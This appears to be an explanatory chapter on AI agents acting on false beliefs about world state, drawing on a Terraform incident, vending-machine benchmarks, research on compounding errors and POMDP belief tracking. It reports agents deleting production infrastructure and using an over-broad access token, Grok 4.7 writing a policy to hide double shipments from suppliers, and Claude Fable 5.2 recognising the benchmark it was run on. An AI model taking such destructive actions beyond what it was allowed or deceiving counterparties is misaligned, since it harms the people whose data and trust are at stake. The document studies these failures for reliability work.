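- `terraform plan` works out what has to change and prints a list.
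- `terraform apply` makes the changes.
- `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the state file.

The state file is therefore a written belief about the world, and Terraform acts on it directly.

Grigorev added the new website to his existing Terraform setup for the DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but combining them would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the entire course platform as not yet built.

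Claude ran `plan` and then `apply`. Grigorev noticed a long list of resources being created, even though the infrastructure already existed. He stopped the agent and asked why. Claude correctly answered that Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. Grigorev canceled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

The agent also had access to the output of `plan`. It could explain what was wrong as soon as Grigorev asked, but it had gone ahead with `apply` without mentioning the problem.

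Grigorev then told Claude to use Amazon's command-line tool to identify the new resources, so that it could delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder, including the missing state file, from his old computer. He pointed Claude to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. Claude unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one.

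Later, the agent wrote, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." It said that Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let the command run.

| Action | What the agent believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Run `plan` and `apply` without the state file | The listed resources need to be created | The course platform was already running, so these were duplicates |
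| Unpack the archive | The old files are there for comparison | The old state file had replaced the current one |
| Run `terraform destroy` | The state file covers only the duplicates | The state file described the live course platform |

The agent's beliefs in the table are inferred from its actions and the reason it gave. Grigorev did not notice the archive being unpacked, so he reconstructed that step afterward. His explanation is still more plausible than the overwriting theory, because it requires only that `destroy` worked normally.

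The command removed the database, the private network, the server cluster, the load balancers and the machine used for secure access. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automated snapshots, which Grigorev had counted on as backups, disappeared with it. When he asked where the database was, Claude correctly told him that it had been deleted.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. The support team found a snapshot that he could not see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables contained 1,943,200 rows.

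### An assumption and a file

Gemini CLI ran its next commands on the assumption that the new folder existed, and nothing in the process required it to state or test that assumption. Terraform's record of the infrastructure was in a file that anyone could open, and a single command would have listed the resources in it. Claude Code had also unpacked the archive itself, so its session history already contained a clue that the file might have changed.

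*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes the state file in this case as stale. The file was old, but it was accurate enough about the course platform for Terraform to find and delete the live resources. The mistake was to assume that the file still listed the duplicates.

By default, Terraform checks the resources listed in its state file against the cloud before it destroys anything. That check could not expose the swap, because the resources in the old file existed, even though they were not the ones the agent was supposed to destroy.

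Read-after-write would not have helped either, because a check after `destroy` would only have shown that the database was already gone. The agent needed to check beforehand that the state file listed only resources created that evening. In PLANEX's terms, this condition belonged in the kernel before the deletion. It stopped being true when the agent unpacked the archive.

Terraform normally gives the user a chance to make such a check by listing the resources it will destroy and waiting for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve" command, which skips this confirmation.

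### Permissions and human choices

Grigorev mainly blames himself for the deletion. "This incident was my fault," he writes. He had let the agent run Terraform commands that he should have reviewed, relied on backups without testing whether he could restore them, and made the database too easy to delete. He told Fortune (2026) that he hoped people would learn from his mistakes. Fortune adds that Claude Code lets users require permission before certain actions, but that some programmers prefer giving it more freedom to save time.

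His reading has strong support. With a separate Terraform setup, as Claude had recommended, the new website's state file would not have included the course platform. Deletion protection would have made AWS block the deletion of the database. Either measure could have saved the data even if the agent had made the same mistake about the file.

Hacker News readers made similar criticisms of Gupta. One pointed out that his request sent the agent outside its project folder, a boundary meant to prevent this sort of accident. Another asked why he had not used Gemini CLI's built-in sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

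*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* groups the DataTalks.Club case with the Replit deletion and a third incident, at the company PocketOS in April 2026. An agent there had a problem with its login details during a routine task. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that allowed far more than the task required, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. In all three cases, the agent's instructions did not stop it, and the data survived because of a recovery layer that the agent could not reach.

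The agents' access explains why their mistakes did so much damage, but not why they made them. Human approval does not always prevent such mistakes, because the person may share the agent's false belief. Grigorev saw that Claude was about to run `destroy` and allowed it because he also thought only the duplicates would be deleted. Gupta had asked for his files to be moved, so a request to approve the move would probably have looked right to him.

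Grigorev's earlier intervention worked because he saw a list of resources to be created and knew that they already existed. Under his new rules, he reads every Terraform plan himself and agents no longer run the commands. He also made several changes to the infrastructure.

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| State file in Amazon's online storage | Every computer uses the same file, so it cannot stay behind on an old one |
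| Deletion protection in Terraform and AWS | Someone has to switch it off before deleting the database |
| Backups outside Terraform | A `destroy` command does not remove them |
| Older versions kept in online storage | Deleted or overwritten backups remain recoverable |
| A test restore every night | Shows that the backup works and keeps a recent copy ready |

Only the shared state file makes Terraform's information about the infrastructure more reliable. The other measures limit the damage when that information is wrong. None of them is foolproof, and Grigorev notes that anyone with the right access can still turn off deletion protection from the command line.

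Grigorev himself had wrongly believed that his backups would outlast the database. The nightly test addresses this with a read-after-write check on the backup that runs without the agent. AWS makes its regular backup at 2 a.m. About an hour later, an automated program builds a new database from it and runs a simple query to confirm the data is readable. The program then stops the new database and deletes the previous night's copy.

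## Vending-Bench: one wrong belief about a delivery ends a simulated business

Gemini CLI and Claude Code did their damage within a few commands, and then their users stepped in. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a simulated vending machine business to show what an agent does with a false belief over a longer period when nobody intervenes. Backlund and Petersson built the simulation at Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. Each part of the job is simple, so the difficulty comes mainly from keeping the business running for months.

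### Where is the order now?

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored each run by the agent's final net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold stock valued at the price the agent paid.

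At each step the model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of the record. It can keep older information only by writing it to a scratchpad or one of two databases. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what the machine has sold and whether new email has arrived.

To buy goods, the agent emails a wholesaler, and another language model writes the wholesaler's replies. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent receives an email about the delivery. A second program, called the sub-agent, stands in for a human worker and moves the goods from storage to the vending machine.

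The agent therefore has to keep track of which goods are in transit, which are in storage and which are in the machine. It gets two emails about each order, a confirmation with an expected arrival date and a later notice that the goods are available. Only the second shows that they have arrived. STRIPS, Shakey's planner, would have listed "the goods are in storage" among the effects of ordering, as though they arrived at once. Many of the agents made a similar mistake.

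The agents treated an order as delivered as soon as the expected date came. The goods often arrived later that day, so when an agent told its sub-agent to restock in the morning, the sub-agent correctly reported that the items were not in storage. Backlund and Petersson found that runs usually went wrong at this point, though they did not count how often.

### The shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run

In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake and could not stock the machine. It also misremembered the bankruptcy rule, believing the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched the web for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that did not exist, and then sent a notice that the business was closing.

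The simulation kept charging the daily fee. The agent complained of unauthorized charges, then reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied, "The business is dead." Hundreds of messages later, it was answering the same prompt with an empty reply.

| What the agent observed | How it interpreted this | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent could not restock | The vending system had failed | The goods had not arrived yet |
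| The machine sold nothing | The business was days from termination | Only unpaid fees could end the run |
| Nobody answered its calls for help | It had to contact senior executives | There was no support team |
| The $2 fee continued after the closure notice | Someone was stealing from a closed business | The business was still open |
| The harness told it to continue | Someone was trying to use a business that no longer existed | This was an automatic reminder |

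The agent never questioned in its emails whether the goods had arrived. Because it assumed they had, it blamed the failed restocking on a system failure. It then formed a second false belief, that emailing a closure notice had closed the business. The next fee was direct evidence that the business was still open, but the agent mistook it for theft because it believed the business had closed.

By then, the agent's own emails about the emergency made up a growing share of its record. Errors in a model's record can make further errors more likely, an effect called self-conditioning.

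The agent was also far from bankruptcy. By its own count, it had lost $24 to fees and had $476 left, which matches the lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run. If that was all cash, it could have paid the daily fee for another 238 days.

### One check, at the right time

Checking the storage inventory could have ended the sequence, but only after the goods had arrived. Right after the failed restocking, the inventory would have shown that the goods were missing, which fit a late delivery as well as a lost one. Later that day or the next morning, the goods would probably have appeared in storage, and the agent could have repeated the restocking request. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have recovered just by waiting for the arrival email or checking again later.

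A run by Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why the timing of inventory checks matters. Haiku checked the inventory only once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It began emailing him legal threats every day. The deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second, and the demands reached $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

The worst o3-mini run also began with an order that the agent wrongly treated as delivered. Later, the model began describing its tool calls in text instead of making them, and did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro likewise treated orders as delivered when they had not arrived. It wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

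One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. It declared its business a failure at message 245 and spent hundreds of messages on complaints and stories about itself. At message 1,081, it returned to a delivery email it had already seen and this time compared the email's date with that of its failed attempt to restock. The email was dated later, so the agent asked the sub-agent to try again, and the machine started selling.

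### Five runs and one human

Sonnet had the highest average net worth, but its worst run sold nothing at all.

| | Mean net worth | Worst net worth | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 65 |

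These results show that a model can manage the business well in one run and fail completely in another, but they give only a rough idea of how often it fails. Sonnet failed to increase its net worth in two of its five runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

The human comparison is weaker still. One person played for five hours and covered 67 simulated days, while o3-mini lasted up to 222. The person's single result beats every model's worst result, but each model had five runs and so more chances to do badly. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary less, partly because their participant thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely in any number of attempts. That is plausible for such a simple job, but they did not test it.

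Vending-Bench also examines whether the breakdowns happened because the memory window had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after the window filled, o3-mini's 34 days after, and Haiku's 24 days before.

The correlation is fragile, because it rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's mean and worst results are identical, so its figures may come from a single run. Even a high correlation would not show that a full window causes breakdowns, since a model that sends more messages per simulated day will tend to fill its window and break down earlier.

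The gaps for Sonnet and Haiku are better evidence that a full window does not cause an immediate breakdown. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. But old messages drop out of a full window, and the comparison of dates cannot rule out that a forgotten order harms the business weeks later.

### Do agents still derail like this?

The leading models of 2026 seem to have largely stopped failing this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs the machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. The simulation is harsher, with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers, suppliers that go out of business and customers who demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders, so the improvement is not due to the models alone.

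Andon Labs reports that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. The published scores support this. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs. Whether that margin is a standard deviation or a standard error, it is too narrow for any run to have ended below $10,000. A run that broke down in its first weeks, as Sonnet's did, would have ended with a few hundred dollars at most.

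By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That is still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs calculates a good strategy could make in a year.

Smaller errors about the state of the business remain common. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that models "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true one in view or made the number up on purpose. Most of the problems it describes are deliberate. For example, Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of hiding from suppliers that they had shipped an order twice, which required it to notice the duplicates.

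Weaker models may still derail. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, far below its starting balance, but the average doesn't show whether it lost track of its stock or traded badly.

新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business and a test question when customers complained. It was partly right, because the simulation does include failing suppliers and refund demands. It ordered in small quantities, missed wholesale discounts, paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods, and had trouble remembering things. It came twelfth with $9,628, so although its suspicions may have lost it money, they did not end the business.

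### AutoVend: losing to a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger simulation that makes it easier to distinguish losing track of stock from managing it badly. One agent spends 180 simulated days running 20 vending machines that share a warehouse. It starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach the warehouse, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan.

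They compared five models with a program that follows fixed rules. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, sets a stock target for each product and restocks every week. Before ordering, it subtracts the goods in stock or already on order from the target.

| | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Product choice score | Average shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 0.992 | 88.9% |
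| Rule-based program | 210.97 | 1.034 | 64.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 0.817 | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 0.622 | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 0.500 | 32.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 0.661 | 42.3% |

All 15 runs made money, so none collapsed as the worst runs of 2025 did. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs. The other four models fell short of the program in every run, but their order is uncertain because each had only three runs in a single simulated world.

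Poor strategy probably explains most of that shortfall. Every morning, the agent receives a report of the stock in each machine, the total stock in the warehouse, and the orders in transit, including any delays. The report includes much of the information that agents in the first Vending-Bench failed to look up. The four weaker models still chose much less profitable products than the program did. Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 also left machines empty while suitable goods sat in the warehouse, even though the report listed the empty machines.

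An agent can keep its machines stocked and still earn much less than another agent. After the first two weeks, neither DeepSeek nor GPT-6.1 Sol let a machine run completely empty, but GPT-6.1 Sol earned about twice as much per machine per day after visit costs. In one case, DeepSeek paid the 35-yuan visit fee to add four items to a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the previous day's visit.

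Errors about stock did occur. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 had the correct total for the warehouse, 4,701 items, and tried to send out 49 batches of particular products. The simulator rejected all 49 because there were not enough of those products. Kimi then ended the day and waited for the next delivery, which is what Sonnet should have done in 2025. Shi and colleagues present such cases as illustrations and do not estimate their effect on results. Measuring it would require running the same agents with and without an explicit stock check, which they suggest for future work.

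In another case, an agent repaired an error without learning from it. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent then sent the three units to one machine. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests and repaired them the same way.

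## The running-sum experiment: how small errors compound over many steps

No single step of the vending machine business was difficult, but a run could last 2,000 messages. Over that many steps, even a low error rate makes a mistake likely.

### From one step to many

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is its horizon length:

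*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Agents with 99% and 99.9% accuracy look almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one can finish jobs ten times as long. The table also shows that an agent able to complete 69 steps half the time can manage only about 10 if it has to succeed nine times out of ten.

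The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Now let it catch and repair a fraction *r* of its errors before they do any harm. A step goes wrong for good with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so the accuracy that counts is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, this comes to 0.999, and the horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. Repairing nine in ten errors therefore helps about as much as making a tenth as many. In practice it helps slightly less, because repairs take extra steps and can go wrong themselves.

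Partial repair helps much less. An agent that repairs half its errors has a horizon of 138 steps, and one that repairs a quarter has a horizon of 92. Silent failures limit how high *r* can go, because an agent cannot deliberately repair an error it has not noticed.

### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the horizon formula and then tested how models behave over many steps. To measure execution alone, they gave the models the plan and all the knowledge needed to carry it out.

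The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. The task has no tools or outside world, and the model only has to keep track of a number it wrote itself.

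The researchers scored the answers in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake so far. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

The experiment covered seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If a model had a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of its runs would still be error-free after 15 turns.

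Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Accuracy fell slowly when they had to add a given number to their own previous total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is managing state, here the running total, while doing the other work.

### A long record or a wrong one?

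Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. This could be due to the growing length of the record or the growing number of mistakes in it. The two increase together in an ordinary run.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's past answers themselves. When every past answer was correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length. They then replaced a chosen share of the answers with wrong ones in the same format. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

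This second effect is called self-conditioning, and it may also have worsened Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run in Vending-Bench. Turn accuracy does not count a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn as an error, so the drop reflects new errors.

Larger models did better on long runs but were no better at handling past mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they lost accuracy as the researchers added errors to it. This may be because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few correct examples in its prompt.

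Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% task accuracy so quickly. Task accuracy counts only runs without a mistake, and those runs contain no earlier error for the model to copy. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, when it lowers *p* in the formula and makes recovery harder on tasks that allow it.

The researchers also tried showing the model only its most recent turns, which helped it keep going for longer. This works because the task requires only the last total and the next word. An agent that could no longer see its early turns might have no record that it had already moved a file. For long puzzles, *LEAD* (2026) describes a compromise that isolates the steps from one another but keeps enough nearby context to correct errors.

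Asking the models to check their previous total on every turn helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled up their context and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering hardly benefited, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

### Models that think before answering

Qwen3 thinking models, which are trained to reason before they answer, did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

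Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The set-up also removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led them to approach each turn afresh. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step still showed the effect.

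In this task, a model can safely ignore its old totals because it can recompute the sum from the words, which are all still in the record. But if a colleague has renamed a file, the model can't work out the new name from the record.

The thinking models could also handle many more steps at once. Another test measured the longest list of words each model could add up in a single turn and still get right at least 80% of the time.

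| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The horizon formula converts these lengths to roughly one unrepaired error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps. Without any written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six steps.

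Later work suggests that thinking does not protect models from every kind of error in their context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave reasoning models problems along with a faulty draft solution. The draft made their answers worse even after they had recognized that it was wrong, and the effect was largest for GPT-OSS-20B. A faulty argument may be harder to set aside than a wrong total because it gives the model reasoning to follow.

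### Tests on other tasks in 2026

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested gpt-oss-120b with real tool calls. The model had to calculate an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 calls that each depended on earlier ones. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model carried four large numbers from call to call. One wrong digit anywhere spoils the result, so the task fits the formula's assumptions unusually well.

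At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts success in about 14% of runs. On the provider where the model worked best, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a hash were correct (62%), which implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. If the 71 other runs, which never produced a hash, all count as failures, success drops to 20% and the implied accuracy to about 99.2%. These lower figures are probably too low, since some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Most attempts broke down within 24 calls when the model's earlier reasoning was not kept in the record.

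In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested how long a single error lasts. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records and numbered each one. It made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps on either of two machines. Serval then changed one of the model's past answers so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number.

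This differs from self-conditioning because the model added one correctly at every later step. Its turn accuracy over those steps would have been perfect, yet every count was wrong. An agent can therefore follow its procedure without further mistakes and still never return to the true state. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each new record, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

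The model also lost count without any planted error, in all 20 runs on both machines, when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. Its accuracy on the other parts of each record changed much less. Harnesses often add instructions or retrieved documents in the same position.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event has to cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through the Codex command-line tool, so the length of task a model can handle depends on the harness as well as the model. The test did not vary the errors in the record, so we can't tell from it whether self-conditioning contributed to the decline.

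### From running sums to real agents

A wrong running total differs from most agent mistakes. Some of an agent's steps matter more than others, since listing a folder twice does no harm but deleting the wrong one may end the task. Many agent errors can also be undone. The environment provides feedback that the running-sum task never does, such as an error message or an unexpected listing. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that the evidence for self-conditioning came from altered histories in tasks that had no environment.

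Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They searched for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, misjudged their progress because of their own past output, or blamed the wrong cause for a failure.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures resembling self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household jobs in a text simulation | 48% |
| WebShop | Shopping on a simulated website | 33% |
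| GAIA | Research questions that require tools | 20% |

These figures show that agents often repeat themselves before they fail, but not that the record caused the repetition. One WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It might have done the same with a clean record because it had no better strategy. To test whether the record was the cause, the researchers would have had to change it and rerun the agent, as they did with the sums. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in these tasks count as wrong is also a matter of judgment.

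### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to more realistic work. He used AI agents' results on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. The results came from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, where length is the time a person needs for the task. Measuring length this way partly accounts for unequal steps, because a bigger step adds more minutes.

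Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. In survival analysis, this chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

The proposal predicts that the task length for 80% success is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

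People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also pointed out that the results combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis in which every model's hazard rate appeared to fall over the course of a task. If that were right, an agent would become less likely to fail at the next step the further it got, which is hard to reconcile with accumulating errors.

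*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curve cannot settle whether the hazard, the risk of failure per minute, declines within a task. Suppose the hazard is 1% for half the tasks and 10% for the other half. Average success is 63% for ten-minute tasks. A single constant hazard would then give 39% for twenty-minute tasks, but the average is 47% because the successes increasingly come from the easier half. The hazard seems to decline even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

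Zhao learns more from repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a comparable 60-minute task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises during a task, the long run is less likely to succeed than the two short runs are to both succeed.

None of Zhao's main analyses found evidence of a declining hazard. In METR's older data, the five strongest models showed signs of a rising hazard. Most of the strongest models in the newer data did too, but that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. The analysis also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, which METR's data cannot confirm. Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard, but so would tasks becoming harder for agents faster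 than they became longer for people.

The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb for how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but it is weak evidence about whether agents recover from errors. Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths and injecting errors along the way, which would apply the running-sum experiment's method to real agent tasks.

### When the error message makes things worse

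Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that when a tool reported an error, the agent became more likely to repeat the same mistake.

Gumaan stopped each model just before a tool call that was going to fail and measured how likely the model was to write that call. The standard harness then added the failed call and its error message to the record, and Gumaan measured again. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

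To find out why, Gumaan kept the call in the record but replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement. The call's presence alone accounted for 83% of the increase. More detailed error messages made almost no difference. The models were mostly copying a string already in the record, and the error message had too little effect to prevent it.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks with different harnesses.

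| What the harness did with a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one exactly | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
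| Used both the description and the block | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the call and the error | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failure from the prompt led to the most repetition. The model always chose the most likely text, so when the harness restored the earlier prompt, the model wrote the same call again. With some randomness, it might have tried something else.

Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. In one run with the standard harness, the model submitted the same invalid file-writing call five times. When repeated calls were blocked, it resubmitted the faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Instructing the model not to repeat calls did raise the success rate, but with only 24 tasks, the instruction's effect on repetition was too uncertain to explain the gain.

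These results mean that a second attempt in the repair formula is not independent of the first. An agent with five attempts left may make the same mistake five times, so extra attempts add little to *r* unless something changes between them.

The copying effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, and Gumaan did not test any model above 1.7 billion parameters. Much larger models also get stuck in loops, though perhaps for other reasons. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models try to reach a target Wikipedia page by following links. Gemini 3 looped in 66% of the inspected runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 61%. In nearly all of these looping runs, the model's reasoning included a statement that it had returned to the same page. On the hard tasks, Claude looped in 92% of its runs and reached the target in only 1% of those.

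## Keeping an explicit belief about the world

Serval's reminders corrected the model's count only because Serval had the correct count. An agent that works on real files has no such source, so it has to estimate their state. In an exact method from planning theory, the agent keeps a probability for every possible state of the world and updates them all after each action and reply.

### States, observations and beliefs

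Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to this problem. They describe a robot in a large office building. The robot's movements sometimes fail, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it stored only its best guess, it would have no reason to stop and read a sign.

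Their formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent receives an observation instead of the state.

| Part | Meaning | In the folder example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states | The archive folder exists, or it does not |
| *A* | The actions | Create the folder, list it, move a file |
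| *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | Probability that action *a* turns state *s* into *s*′ | Creating the folder works 95% of the time |
| Ω | The possible observations | A listing with the folder in it, or without |
| *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) | Probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to *s*′ | A listing is right 99% of the time |
| *R*(*s*, *a*) | Reward for taking action *a* in state *s* | A large penalty for moving files to a missing folder |

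A belief *b* gives each state *s* a probability *b*(*s*). After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*)

The sum gives the predicted probability of *s*′. It adds up all the ways the world could have reached *s*′, each weighted by how likely the agent thought the starting state was. The factor in front corrects this prediction, raising the probability of states that would probably have produced this observation and lowering the probability of the others. The agent then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

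An agent that keeps this belief can discard its record, because the future depends on the past only through the present state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore lead to the same predictions for any future action. Statisticians call such a summary of the past a sufficient statistic.

Kaelbling and colleagues therefore split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which chooses an action from the belief. In a basic language agent, one model does both jobs each time it reads the record.

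### The tiger problem

Their main worked example has two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

The agent starts at 50–50. If it hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" rises to 85%. Opening the right-hand door would now be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so paying 1 point to listen again is better. If the second sound also comes from the left, the belief becomes

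0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 97%

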